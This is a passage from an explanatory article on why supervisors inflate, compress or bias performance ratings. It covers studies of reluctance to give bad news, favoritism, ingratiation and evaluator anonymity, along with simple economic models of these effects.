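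The effect varied widely between studies, and sampling error accounted for only 2% of the variation. Three studies supplied 92% of the total sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight to keep those three from dominating the average. They estimated that the effect in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 1.11 standard deviations, so in some workplaces ratings for pay may be harsher than ratings for research.

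The comparison also can't show how lenient either kind of rating is, because ratings for research may be too high themselves. It doesn't isolate sympathy for the subordinate as the cause either, because a manager who knows that a rating will affect someone's pay may also dread the conversation that follows a low one.

Prendergast and Topel doubted that a firm could keep ratings honest for long by collecting one set for pay and another for other decisions, because it would be tempted to use the honest ratings for pay as well. Promotions usually affect pay too, so supervisors would have a reason to distort both sets.

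## Why do supervisors avoid giving bad news?

In the models above, the supervisor picks a number and sends it to the firm. Most real supervisors also have to tell the subordinate, often face to face. To avoid giving bad news, they can raise the score, they can keep an accurate score but soften or omit the comment that explains it, or they can postpone or skip the review. Only raising the score is leniency, so company rating records can't show the other two.

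Some supervisors avoid giving bad news to spare the subordinate distress or the loss of a job. Others want to avoid an argument or the work of justifying a low rating. Still others believe that criticism would discourage the person and make their work worse.

### The MUM effect

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, participants learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. They were more willing to mention which kind it was when the news was good. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as past dealings with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

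People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they will never meet the recipient, which fear of an awkward conversation can't explain. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers deliberately left postcards on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. People who found them forwarded more cards with good news for the addressee than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

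Psychologists disagree about whether people withhold bad news to protect themselves or the recipient. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 US college students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. In the scenario, the friend then asked in person, by text or by email whether they knew the result. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed, and how the friend asked made no difference. If the students had mainly worried about how they would look, they should have been more reluctant when asked face to face.

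Dibble also found that the students' reluctance rose much more steeply with fear of upsetting the friend (a standardized coefficient of 0.79) than with fear of being blamed (0.12). But this calculation combined students who had good news with those who had bad news. Those with good news had little reason to fear upsetting anyone and little reluctance to speak, which would produce a strong correlation even if the fear did not cause the reluctance.

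Earlier studies mostly pointed to self-protection. Dibble lists several, including *Withholding negative feedback* (Jeffries and Hornsey, 2012). Many of them observed what people did, whereas Dibble asked how reluctant people would feel. Both findings could be right, since concern for the other person may make bad news unpleasant to give, while people's concern for themselves may affect how they give it. Dibble also cites a 1999 experiment by Sussman and Sproull, in which people delivered bad news more fully and with less distortion by email than in person.

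Supervisors probably have more reason to protect themselves than Dibble's students did. The students were only passing on an exam score, and the friend had nobody else to blame for it. A supervisor both makes the judgment and delivers it, so the subordinate can dispute it and hold the supervisor responsible.

### Reasons that managers give

Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed 60 executives at large organizations for *Behind the Mask* (1987), and many openly described adjusting appraisals for their own purposes. Some inflated ratings to get a subordinate a raise, to protect someone with personal problems, or to avoid leaving a permanent record of a bad year. Some wanted to avoid a confrontation, or to keep outsiders from learning about problems in their department. Others thought an accurate rating would damage motivation. A few inflated ratings to get an unwanted employee promoted out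 of the department.

The executives also described deflating ratings, for example to shock someone into working harder or to build a case for dismissal. Research by Wang, Wong and Kwong, summarized by HKUST (2010), similarly found that raters may inflate one person's rating and deflate another's, depending on the raters' goals and each person's performance. Interviews like those with the executives can show what managers are willing to admit, but not how often or how much they distort ratings.

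After 2009, many US states introduced stricter teacher evaluations because the old ones had rated almost everyone satisfactory. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, compiled the results from 24 of these states. In most of them, fewer than 1% of teachers received the lowest rating. The share rated anywhere below proficient ranged from 0.7% to 28.7% across the states.

Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators in a large urban district. Brown University's *Even after reforms, few ineffective teachers are identified as ineffective, study finds* (2017) reports that in 2012–13 the evaluators privately considered 27.1% of teachers in their schools below proficient, but only 6.6% of teachers were rated that low. Two years later, the share they considered below proficient had fallen to just over 19%, while the share rated that low had barely changed, at 6.3%.

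In interviews, principals gave reasons that fit all three motives. Some wanted to protect teachers from losing their jobs, or thought it unfair to give a low rating to someone the school couldn't help. Others wanted to avoid a confrontation, or feared that the district would replace a weak teacher with a worse one. Still others gave new or motivated teachers credit for their potential, or worried that a low rating would make a teacher focus on its consequences and stop listening to advice. The Fordham Institute's *Teacher evaluation reforms and the distribution of teacher effectiveness* adds that some feared giving a disproportionate share of low ratings to non-white teachers.

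Many principals also mentioned the time needed to give a low rating, which required them to observe the teacher, document the problems and write an improvement plan. *Principals Are Loath to Give Teachers Bad Ratings* (Loewus, 2017) quotes Marilyn Boerke, a former principal who described having to submit 32 evaluations in June. Without documentation to prove that a teacher was ineffective, she said, "you'd err on the side of effective".

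This burden of proof leads even a supervisor who feels no sympathy and doesn't mind conflict to rate leniently. It also means that delay can inflate ratings. Boerke thought it unfair to give a poor evaluation to a teacher the principal had not repeatedly visited and advised, so a principal who puts off those visits in the fall may have to give a generous rating in June. Better evidence should reduce the inflation, as in Golman and Bhatia's model, but here the supervisor has to spend scarce time collecting it.

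Part of the gap between private and official ratings may therefore reflect proper caution. An evaluator can tell a researcher that a quarter of the staff are weak without having evidence against any particular teacher. Boerke also said the principals she knew did not avoid difficult conversations. Dwayne Young, a retired administrator, told Loewus that assessing teaching could be hard, but giving honest feedback was not.

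### Private and official ratings of the same teachers

Grissom and Loeb (2017), in *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, compared principals' private ratings of teachers with the official evaluations the same principals gave those teachers. In spring 2012, they interviewed 98 principals in Miami-Dade County, Florida, and asked each to rate up to four named teachers from 1 (very ineffective) to 6 (very effective). The official evaluations came from the end of that school year and used a four-point scale, where 3 meant "effective" and 4 meant "highly effective".

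| Private rating of classroom teaching (1–6) | Teachers | Average official rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 39 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 71 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 120 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 94 | 3.77 |

The two scales differ, and the official evaluation covered other parts of the job, so the table doesn't show exactly how inflated the official ratings were. But the 13 teachers with private ratings of 1 or 2 for both their teaching and their work outside the classroom still received official ratings averaging 3.2, slightly better than "effective". Across the district, only 2.9% of teachers scored below "effective" on any of the seven standards that principals judged. New teachers also received higher official ratings than their private ratings predicted, which is consistent with principals elsewhere giving credit for potential.

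In the official ratings, principals still distinguished between stronger and weaker teachers, but mostly by choosing between "effective" and "highly effective". Grissom and Loeb compared both sets of ratings with each teacher's "value added", an estimate of how much the teacher raised students' test scores. In math, the correlation was 0.42 for the private ratings and 0.31 for the official ones. In reading, both were 0.22.

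A district that knows this can treat a 3 as a warning, but a teacher who takes the word "effective" literally will not know there is a problem.

### Do people punish low ratings?

Sebald and Walzl (2012), in *Subjective performance evaluations and reciprocity in principal-agent relations*, tested whether people retaliate against low ratings. They paired 186 participants at the University of Copenhagen. In each pair, a worker clicked away boxes on a screen while an evaluator watched. The evaluator earned more when the worker cleared more boxes. Neither learned the true result until the end. Each privately estimated the share of boxes cleared, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the evaluator then chose a band to give the worker as feedback.

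In one version of the experiment, the better the feedback, the more money the worker received from the evaluator. In the other, the worker earned 200 points whatever the feedback. The worker could then take up to 100 points from the evaluator, paying a quarter of a point for each point taken. Before seeing their feedback, workers stated how much they would take for each possible feedback band.

| Feedback compared with the worker's own estimate | Workers chose to punish when pay depended on feedback | Workers chose to punish when pay was fixed |
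|---|---|---|
| Lower | 78% of cases | 60% of cases |
| Higher | About 30% | About 28% |

The workers with fixed pay were willing to give up money to punish feedback that did not affect their pay. Some would punish even flattering feedback, so the 60% should be compared with 28% rather than zero. Most of these cases were hypothetical. Only six workers with fixed pay actually received feedback below their own estimate, and the median punishment among them was 30.5 points.

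These workers could not compare the feedback with their true performance, so they judged it against their own estimates. An accurate rating therefore does little to protect a supervisor whose subordinate overestimates their own performance. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a later experiment by Bellemare and Sebald in which overconfident workers punished evaluators for rating them below their own estimates, while underconfident workers did not.

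In an MTurk experiment, Kusterer and Sliwka told workers their true performance along with their rating, then had them choose how to divide money with the supervisor. Workers who were rated too low gave up 23 cents on average to give the supervisor 42 cents, while those rated too high gave up 33 cents to give 59 cents. Workers punished underrating by giving less, and they also rewarded overrating. The reaction was about as strong when the rating did not affect the worker's pay. Random matching makes it unlikely that the difference arose because friendlier workers got better ratings.

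Retaliation is easy to add to the formula from the previous section, *b* = *ηt*/*p*. Suppose the supervisor expects to lose *c* dollars for each point by which the rating falls short of the subordinate's own estimate. Until the rating reaches that estimate, raising it by a point is worth *ηt* + *c* to the supervisor, so

*b* = (*ηt* + *c*) / *p*

In the earlier example, *ηt* was $10 and *p* was $2, so the supervisor added five points. If *c* is $4, the supervisor adds up to seven. A supervisor who is indifferent to the subordinate (*η* = 0) adds up to two points instead of none. Fear of retaliation doesn't change the ratings of subordinates who would have been satisfied anyway. If weak performers overestimate themselves the most, it raises their ratings the most, which compresses ratings as well as inflating them.

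It is less clear how much evaluators act on this fear. In Sebald and Walzl's fixed-pay version, feedback was on average 5.4 percentage points above the evaluator's private estimate. Some of this may have been kindness, because there was no comparison group in which workers could not punish. Evaluators could have given everyone the top band at no cost, but the typical evaluator reported honestly. When better feedback reduced the evaluator's own pay, feedback averaged 7.4 points below the private estimate, despite the threat of punishment.

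These experiments probably understate the fear in a workplace, because their participants had no further dealings with each other. A manager has to keep working with an unhappy subordinate, or find a replacement if the subordinate leaves.

### An accurate score without the reason

Suppose an analyst deserves a 2 out of 5 because two clients have complained that her reports arrive late and make the figures they need hard to find. Her manager gives her a 2, but writes only that she should "continue to develop her communication". By the definitions used so far, this evaluation shows no leniency, centrality or favoritism, and the firm can use the score for pay and promotion. But the analyst doesn't know what to change, so she might sign up for a course in public speaking and keep sending late reports.

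A wish to avoid an argument explains the manager's silence better than a wish to spare the employee's feelings, because the low score will already have hurt them. She can dispute a specific complaint, ask who made it and give her own account. She needs to hear the complaint for the same reason. The manager's evidence contains errors, and she may know that another department delivered the data late, or that one client had asked for the long version. If she never hears the complaint, she can't correct a mistake in it, and the same mistake may affect next year's score.

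Some of the principals in Kraft and Gilmour's study withheld poor ratings so that teachers would stay receptive to criticism. If the principals then gave that criticism frankly, the teachers learned more about their own performance than an analyst would learn from the inflated ratings. Judging an evaluation system therefore requires knowing what supervisors tell their subordinates as well as what scores they submit.

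It is unclear whether the analyst would improve if she heard the complaint. Leeds University Business School's *Does negative feedback motivate workers, or deter learning?* describes the research as contradictory, with some studies finding that criticism encourages reflection and experimentation and others finding that it damages self-esteem and makes people defensive. A manager who withholds criticism to protect someone's motivation may therefore sometimes be right, but that is a weak excuse in the analyst's case because she has already received the discouraging score.

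## When does being liked raise a rating?

Goodwill toward all subordinates makes ratings lenient. Favoritism arises when a supervisor cares more about some subordinates than others, so that *η* in the formula *b* = *ηt*/*p* differs between them. Favoritism is hard to detect because a supervisor who gives a close colleague a high rating may have a good reason.

Suppose two sales representatives bring in the same revenue, but the one who often has lunch with the manager gets a 5 and the other gets a 4. The manager may simply like the first one. Or the manager may favor a group the first one belongs to, such as men or people from the same town, and would have raised the rating of any other member too. Or the manager may have learned over lunch that the representative spends hours training new staff, which revenue doesn't measure, and the 5 may be accurate.

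### Telling liking from better knowledge

A supervisor who knows someone's work well has a less noisy signal of it and should discount the signal less. Good workers' ratings then rise and weak workers' ratings fall, but the average stays the same. In Golman and Bhatia's model, the average falls because a better-informed supervisor needs a smaller safety margin. Higher average ratings for close subordinates therefore suggest that liking raised them, unless those subordinates really are better workers. They may be better because poor performers tend to leave or lose their jobs, so people who have worked for one supervisor for years may do good work that the available figures don't capture.

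An independent measure of the same work helps show whether a rating reflects friendship or good work, and so does a change of supervisor that the employee did not choose. A rating based on friendship should fall when a stranger takes over, while one based on good work should recover from any drop once the new supervisor has seen that work. Researchers can also check whether ratings predict later performance better than current output alone does, which ratings based only on liking would not do. To find favoritism toward a group, researchers can compare how one supervisor rates members and outsiders whom the supervisor knows equally well.

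### Ratings compared with measured work

Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, used call center records that included both supervisors' ratings and several more objective measures of performance. They found strong evidence that employees in smaller teams got higher ratings than others with similar objective results, as they expected if closer social ties bias evaluations upward. They found weaker evidence that supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had rated before. Supervisors of small teams also know each person's work better, but that alone should not raise the average rating. However, low ratings may be more awkward to give in a small team, so the higher ratings could reflect fear of conflict rather than favoritism.

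*Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* (2020) examines a major car dealership in Taiwan, where supervisors had to fit their ratings to a forced distribution. Supervisors gave higher ratings to subordinates they had worked with for longer, and lower ratings to those whose ages differed more from their own. The ratings also predicted promotions and later performance, after controlling for objective performance at the time. The link with promotions is weak evidence that the ratings were informative, since managers may consult them when deciding whom to promote. The link with later performance suggests that supervisors knew something useful that the objective measures missed. So liking and knowledge may both have affected the ratings. A better test would check whether the extra points that come with a long relationship also predict later performance.

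*Are Referrals More Productive or More Likeable?* (Shwed and Kalev, 2013) came closer to separating the two. It studied 357 sales employees at a global information technology firm, 156 of whom were referrals, meaning an acquaintance had recommended them. The firm first recorded how much of their sales quota employees met. Employees and managers then filled in a questionnaire on topics such as effort and teamwork, which produced an average score. Finally, the manager used this score and personal discretion to choose a final score from 1 to 5. Top management wanted equal numbers of employees at each of the five final scores because the earlier scores bunched near the top.

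Only the final score had consequences. The top fifth received a bonus, and the firm usually dismissed anyone who was placed in the bottom category twice in a row.

| Measure | Referred employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales quota met | 103% | 102% |
| Questionnaire score (maximum 5) | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| Final score (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.31 |

Among employees with the same questionnaire score and similar jobs, experience and pay, those with a referral got final scores about 0.17 points higher. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it needs repeating elsewhere. If referred employees had been better at something that sales figures miss, such as teamwork, their questionnaire scores should have been higher too. But their advantage appeared only in the final score, which determined bonuses and dismissals. This pattern still fits the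 formula, which predicts bias there because *t* is zero for a score that doesn't affect pay.

The managers did not necessarily know the referred employees personally. Shwed and Kalev suggest that an employee's acquaintances may spread favorable stories that reach the manager indirectly. A manager who has heard such stories may believe that the higher score is fair. Shwed and Kalev also cite a 2012 study by Pinkston, which found that workers referred by the employer's friends or relatives were no more productive than others but earned higher wages.

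### Favoring a group

Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2023), in *The Old Boys' Club*, studied a large financial institution that rotated its managers, so employees gained and lost bosses for reasons largely unrelated to their work. Employees who had more face-to-face contact with managers were promoted faster. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that men ended up in higher pay grades after gaining a male manager and in lower ones after losing one. Women's pay grades did not change in either case. Cullen and Perez-Truglia estimate that contact with managers could explain a third of the gender gap in promotions at the firm.

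The proposed explanation for this apparent favoritism toward men as a group is that men socialize more with male bosses, and that the socializing helps their careers. If male managers instead favored men regardless of how much they socialized, a firm could not close the gap by giving women equal time with the boss.

A gap between two groups' ratings does not by itself show favoritism, because the groups may differ in performance or in the jobs they do. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, found that white women received higher ratings than men, and that people of color received lower ratings than white employees. They wondered whether managers were copying these differences from employees' self-ratings, since women of color rated themselves lowest. When a disruption left managers without the self-ratings, the gaps remained,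 because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead. An unfair first rating can therefore keep later ratings unfair for years without any new favoritism.

Prendergast and Topel distinguish between predictable and unpredictable bias against a group. As with leniency, the firm can correct for a bias against women if all supervisors share it equally, but not if it varies between supervisors in ways the firm can't see. In their model, only the unpredictable kind affects how the firm designs pay. They note that this depends on a fine-grained rating scale. If supervisors can only report "good" or "bad", even a predictable bias is much harder to undo.

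Supervisors may also overcorrect. Prendergast and Topel describe a supervisor who sees a minority worker perform badly but inflates the rating to avoid looking racist. Some principals in Kraft and Gilmour's study expressed a similar worry about giving low ratings to non-white teachers.

### Weaker bonuses and more rules

A firm that can't prevent favoritism can reduce its effect by tying less pay to the rating. In the earlier example, the supervisor gave a favorite five extra points worth $100 each, an undeserved gain of $500. If the firm doubles the value of a point to $200, the supervisor adds ten points and the gain quadruples to $2,000. If the firm halves the value to $50, the supervisor adds only 2.5 points and the gain falls by three quarters, to $125.

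Prendergast and Topel identify two problems that may make a smaller bonus worthwhile. Employees who might end up with a boss who dislikes them will want higher pay for taking that risk, and distorted ratings lead the firm to put people in the wrong jobs. However, a smaller bonus also gives employees less reason to work hard.

The firm should also rely more on information that supervisors can't distort, even if it is less accurate. Suppose pay depends on both the supervisor's rating and a crude measure that management collects itself. A statistician would weight each according to its reliability, counting favoritism as one source of error in the rating. Prendergast and Topel show that when favoritism is harmful, the firm should give the rating less weight than a statistician would, because more weight gives supervisors more reason to distort it. In the extreme case where employees don't mind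 risk, the firm should use the rating only to assign jobs, not to set pay.

The firm therefore commits itself to ignoring information it knows to be useful, which is how Prendergast and Topel explain many bureaucratic rules. Seniority, for example, is a poor guide to effort, but no supervisor can falsify it. They cite a 1984 finding by Freeman and Medoff that only 14% of nonunion firms based layoffs on productivity alone. They also describe an economics department that granted tenure to anyone with six articles in refereed journals, provided one was in a top-five journal, and gave little weight to senior colleagues' opinions of the research. The department allegedly adopted the rule after earlier cases of favoritism. Firms also have other reasons for such rules, since a seniority list is easy to apply and hard to dispute.

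In a 1993 working-paper version, Prendergast and Topel add that firms may attach wages to jobs, so that promotion becomes the main reward for good performance. But that only helps if favoritism affects promotions less than it affects bonuses. At the bank that Cullen and Perez-Truglia studied, contact with the boss affected promotions too.

### When favoritism pays

In Prendergast and Topel's model, favoritism has a benefit for the firm as well as the drawbacks described so far. Supervisors enjoy being able to help people they like and hurt people they dislike, so they will accept a lower salary for a job that lets them do it.

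In the earlier example, the supervisor valued each extra point for a favorite at $10. Five extra points are worth $50 to the supervisor and bring an expected fine of $25, for a net gain of $25. The firm collects the fine and can also pay the supervisor $25 less, so it recovers the full $50. But it has to pay subordinates extra for the risk of gaining or losing $500 depending on whether the supervisor likes them. If that extra pay is less than $50, and no job assignments depend on the rating, favoritism makes the firm better off.

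The firm can also choose the best price for bias, *p*. If misplaced employees are not a concern, the best *p* rises with the square of the bonus per rating point. Doubling the bonus then quadruples *p*, so a favorite gets half as many extra points, each worth twice as much. Because the undeserved gain in dollars stays the same, favoritism gives the firm no reason to weaken the bonus. If distorted ratings also put people in the wrong jobs, the firm sets *p* even higher. At that price, a little more favoritism would benefit supervisors more than it would cost everyone else, so the firm does best with a stronger bonus than it would choose without favoritism.

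This result holds only if the firm can set the price freely. Because fines also depend on random error in management's own observation, supervisors who dislike risk may need smaller fines. Fines may also have to both control favoritism and make supervisors observe their subordinates carefully, and one price can't always do both. In either case favoritism may become excessive, and a weaker bonus may again be the best response.

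The model also treats a supervisor's pleasure in hurting a disliked subordinate as a benefit like any other. Prendergast and Topel accept that a firm could profit from accommodating such prejudice, though they add that higher pay compensates employees for it. This compensation depends on employees knowing the risk in advance and having other jobs to choose from. Prendergast and Topel cite a 1979 survey of 128 firms as evidence that firms give supervisors a lot of power. Almost half of the firms had not overturned any supervisor's decision in the period covered. But firms may uphold these decisions because most of them are right, or to avoid undermining managers.

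Another way to discourage favoritism is to give supervisors a share of what their subordinates produce. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, cite a 2009 study by Bandiera and colleagues, who found that managers on fixed wages favored workers they had social ties to, regardless of ability. A manager who loses money when able workers go unrewarded has a reason not to play favorites. But Prendergast and Topel point out that such a manager can also profit by refusing to pay subordinates what they have earned.

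### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

Subordinates can also improve their ratings without doing better work or being likable. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why a worker might echo the boss's opinion even when the boss doesn't enjoy flattery.

Suppose a firm wants a worker to forecast sales of a new product. It can't observe how much research the worker does, and there are no sales yet to compare the forecast with. The boss has also studied the market, so a worker who did careful research will usually come closer to the boss's forecast than one who guessed. The firm can therefore reward research by paying more when the two forecasts are close. But a worker who has some idea of the boss's forecast can also earn the reward by shifting their own toward it.

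If the worker's research points to 60,000 units and the boss's points to 40,000, and the two are equally reliable, the best forecast is 50,000. Suppose the worker has heard roughly what the boss expects and reports 50,000. The boss takes this as an independent opinion, averages it with 40,000 and plans for 45,000. If the worker reports 40,000, the boss learns nothing new and may become more confident in the 40,000 figure. The boss could correct for this by working out how much the worker had heard, but that is usually impossible to know.

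The worker conforms because the firm needs some way to reward effort. The firm may therefore do better by dropping incentive pay and accepting less research in return for honest reports. Prendergast also expects firms with this problem to centralize decisions more than they otherwise would.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, leads the worker to do the research and report it truthfully. This weakens the theoretical claim that conformity is unavoidable, but ordinary bonus schemes may still produce it, since few firms design contracts with this problem in mind.

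Supervisors can also become yes men when a firm checks their ratings against management's own impressions, because this gives them a reason to guess those impressions. Prendergast and Topel list this among the problems with monitoring supervisors directly.

### A model of ingratiation

Agreeing with the boss can also raise a worker's rating by making the boss like the worker more. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos add this to Prendergast and Topel's model. The worker and the manager each hold an opinion on some issue, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The manager states an opinion first, and the worker then chooses how hard to work and what opinion to express. The closer the worker's stated opinion is to the manager's, the more the manager tends to like the worker, and the more the manager inflates the rating. The worker loses utility by misrepresenting an opinion, and the loss grows with the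 square of the distance between the stated opinion and the real one.

The worker balances the two and ends up somewhere in between:

stated opinion = (*k* × manager's opinion + (1 + *c*) × real opinion) / (*k* + 1 + *c*)

Here *k* is *t*²/*p*, so it rises with the bonus per rating point and falls as the firm penalizes favoritism more heavily. The cost of the worker's effort is *c*. Suppose a worker's real opinion is 0.2 and the manager's is 0.8. If *k* and *c* are both 1, the worker claims an opinion of 0.4, a third of the way to the manager's. If the firm doubles the bonus and effort stays the same, *k* becomes 4 and the worker claims 0.6.

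A worker whose manager has favorites flatters the manager and works less, while one whose manager has none gains nothing by agreeing and is honest. The drop in effort follows from the assumption that pretending is more difficult for someone who is working hard. Without that assumption, the worker would work as hard as under a manager with no favorites and flatter more, claiming an opinion of 0.5 instead of 0.4 when *k* is 1.

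Flattery raises the worker's pay if the firm penalizes favoritism lightly. If the penalty is heavy, flattery lowers the worker's pay, because the worker also works less and loses more pay from that than the flattery adds. The manager earns less in both cases, because a more biased rating brings a larger fine, but may still be happier overall because a subordinate they like is better paid.

A manager who suspects flattery can correct for it. If the manager's opinion is 0.1 and the worker claims 0.5, the manager should infer that the worker's real opinion is above 0.5. In Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model, the correction lowers the worker's pay and raises the firm's profit, but they assume the worker doesn't anticipate it.

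In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Robin and colleagues, workers could revise their opinions before the manager saw them. Many moved toward the manager's opinion, especially those who had learned they had performed badly. Managers who became aware that workers could do this gave less weight to agreement when deciding pay.

### Hiding who will do the rating

Influence activities are difficult to observe in a real workplace because people hide them and an eager employee may simply be hardworking. To address this, De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces (*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*). The participants were recent college graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships, working as clerks, teachers or nurses. Most wanted a permanent job, which required a good evaluation.

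Each graduate had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader. Both assigned work, but only one's evaluation counted. The researchers chose this evaluator at random. At the start of the evaluation cycle, they told two thirds of the graduates which supervisor it would be, and told the rest only that the evaluator would be chosen at the end. They didn't tell the supervisors. About nine months later, they collected ratings from both supervisors and from colleagues, whose opinions did not count toward promotion.

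When the graduates knew which supervisor was the evaluator, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. When they didn't know, there was no significant gap. The evaluator was chosen at random, so the gap must have come from the graduates knowing who it was.

Hiding the evaluator's identity also improved the graduates' work, by most measures:

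| Measure | Average across all graduates | Change when the evaluator was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent job | 87% | +3.5 percentage points |
| Other supervisor's rating (1–7) | 5.11 | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's rating (1–7) | 5.19 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Monthly pay | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan |

De Janvry and colleagues attribute this to a change in the graduates' incentives. If a graduate knows which supervisor is the evaluator, a favor for that supervisor is certain to go to the right person. If either supervisor might be the evaluator, the same favor has only a 50% chance of helping, while work that both supervisors value helps in either case. The rating the evaluator gave hardly changed, because the evaluator benefited from better general work but lost the special attention.

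Nurses earned 116 yuan more when they didn't know their evaluator, equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts a month. This pay difference is useful evidence because the extra money came from bonuses for things like attendance and overtime, which did not depend on the supervisors' annual evaluations. However, the estimate is imprecise because there were only 193 nurses.

About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed posts. Dropout rates were similar in both groups, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for dropout.

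Much of what the graduates did to influence their evaluators was real work. Those who knew who their evaluator was reported that this supervisor assigned them a larger share of their tasks, by about 3 percentage points. They were also 7 points more likely to say that their most important task came from the evaluator, and they improved more in the areas the evaluator cared about. None of this happened when the evaluator's identity was hidden. An evaluator who rated these graduates higher may have been reporting accurately on the work he saw. So influence activities can harm an organization even when its supervisors are honest and have no favorites.

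The researchers could not directly observe personal favors, such as making tea for the evaluator or collecting his children from school, so they relied on weaker, indirect evidence. About 15% of graduates named their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job, and hiding the evaluator's identity reduced that share by 3 percentage points. It did not change the share who named their relationship with colleagues.

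Changes in the evaluators' behavior after they learned of their role probably don't explain the gap. In the group where graduates knew who the evaluator was, about two thirds of supervisors found out whether they had been chosen only after they had given their ratings, and the gap was almost the same among them. Evaluators also assigned no more work than the other supervisors and were no more familiar with the graduates' performance.

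The graduates were right to care who the evaluator was. Their chance of getting a permanent job was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra point the evaluator gave them, while the other supervisor's rating made no significant difference.

Chinese officials are known to favor people from their own hometown, and the experiment also shows where this favoritism came from. When graduates knew who would evaluate them, an evaluator from the same hometown rated them 0.19 points higher than one from elsewhere. When they didn't know, a shared hometown made no significant difference, although the supervisors still knew where the graduates came from. If supervisors had spontaneously favored people from their hometown, the advantage should have appeared in both groups. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that it came mainly from the graduates, who probably found it easier to win over someone from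 home. The data can't rule out a small spontaneous preference of up to about 0.1 points. A shared gender or level of education had no clear effect in either group.

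## Do generous and bunched ratings harm performance, and what curbs them?

Favoritism can lead employees to spend effort on pleasing the evaluator. Leniency and centrality could harm performance more directly, by reducing the reward for good work. Economists have traditionally expected both to weaken incentives, but the evidence that centrality is harmful is stronger than the evidence that leniency is. The difference matters when a firm chooses a remedy, because most remedies lower generous ratings as well as spreading out bunched ones.

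### What each bias does to incentives

An employee's incentive to work better is the extra pay she would earn for it. Suppose a firm pays $100 per rating point and an employee could improve her performance by ten points. With an accurate supervisor, she would gain $1,000. If the supervisor adds five points to everyone's rating, she still gains $1,000. If the supervisor halves the differences between employees' ratings, she gains only $500. The firm could restore her incentive by paying $200 per point, but only if it knew how much the supervisor had compressed the ratings.

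Leniency can also weaken incentives if the scale has only a few grades. When a supervisor gives a 5 to everyone who deserves a 4, an employee who already deserves a 4 has no reason to do better.

In *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, Bol (2011) examined leniency and centrality in subjective ratings at a large bank in the Netherlands. Both biases were stronger where information about performance was hard to gather and where managers had close relationships with employees. Employees improved less where managers compressed ratings more, as the standard argument predicts, but leniency was followed by better performance. Bol's explanation is that employees consider generous ratings fairer and work harder when they feel fairly treated.

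This is a correlation, and managers who rate generously may differ in other ways. Some may have noticed potential that showed up in the following year's results, much as school principals give new teachers credit for promise. A close relationship with the manager might also help an employee improve, regardless of the rating. But close relationships were also associated with centrality, which was followed by less improvement, so closeness alone can't easily explain both results.

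Other evidence supports the finding on centrality. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) cites a 2017 study by Künneke in which supervisors whose ratings varied more did more to improve their subordinates' performance. These supervisors may also be better at explaining what each person should change, so the spread of ratings may not be what improved performance.

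### Why underrating discourages people more than overrating

A rating error can take a reward away from someone who earned it or give one to someone who didn't. Let *α* be the chance that an employee who does the work misses the reward, and *β* the chance that an employee who doesn't do it receives the reward anyway. The expected gain from working is then

(1 − *α* − *β*) × reward

The two errors are equally discouraging under this formula. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016), in *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal*, tested whether people respond equally to both.

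Their 84 participants, in Rome, counted the 1s in tables of 50 digits. After ten minutes of this, which measured each person's speed, they chose whether to continue for another 40 minutes. Anyone who continued had to reach 90% of their earlier pace to qualify for a reward of €6.60. A computer acted as the supervisor, and the participants knew how often it would make mistakes:

- Under the fair contract, it made none.
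- Under the severe contract, it withheld the reward from 80% of those who reached the target.
- Under the lenient contract, it gave the reward to 80% of those who didn't reach the target.

Each participant made a choice for each of the three contracts before the computer randomly selected one to carry out. Working raised expected pay by €1.32 under both the severe and the lenient contract. Some participants also received €5.28 regardless of what they did.

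| Fixed payment | Chose to work, fair contract | Chose to work, severe contract | Chose to work, lenient contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 33% | 63% |
| €5.28 | 91% | 55% | 71% |

Both errors discouraged work. Across the two payment levels, severity reduced the share who worked by 43 percentage points and leniency by 20.

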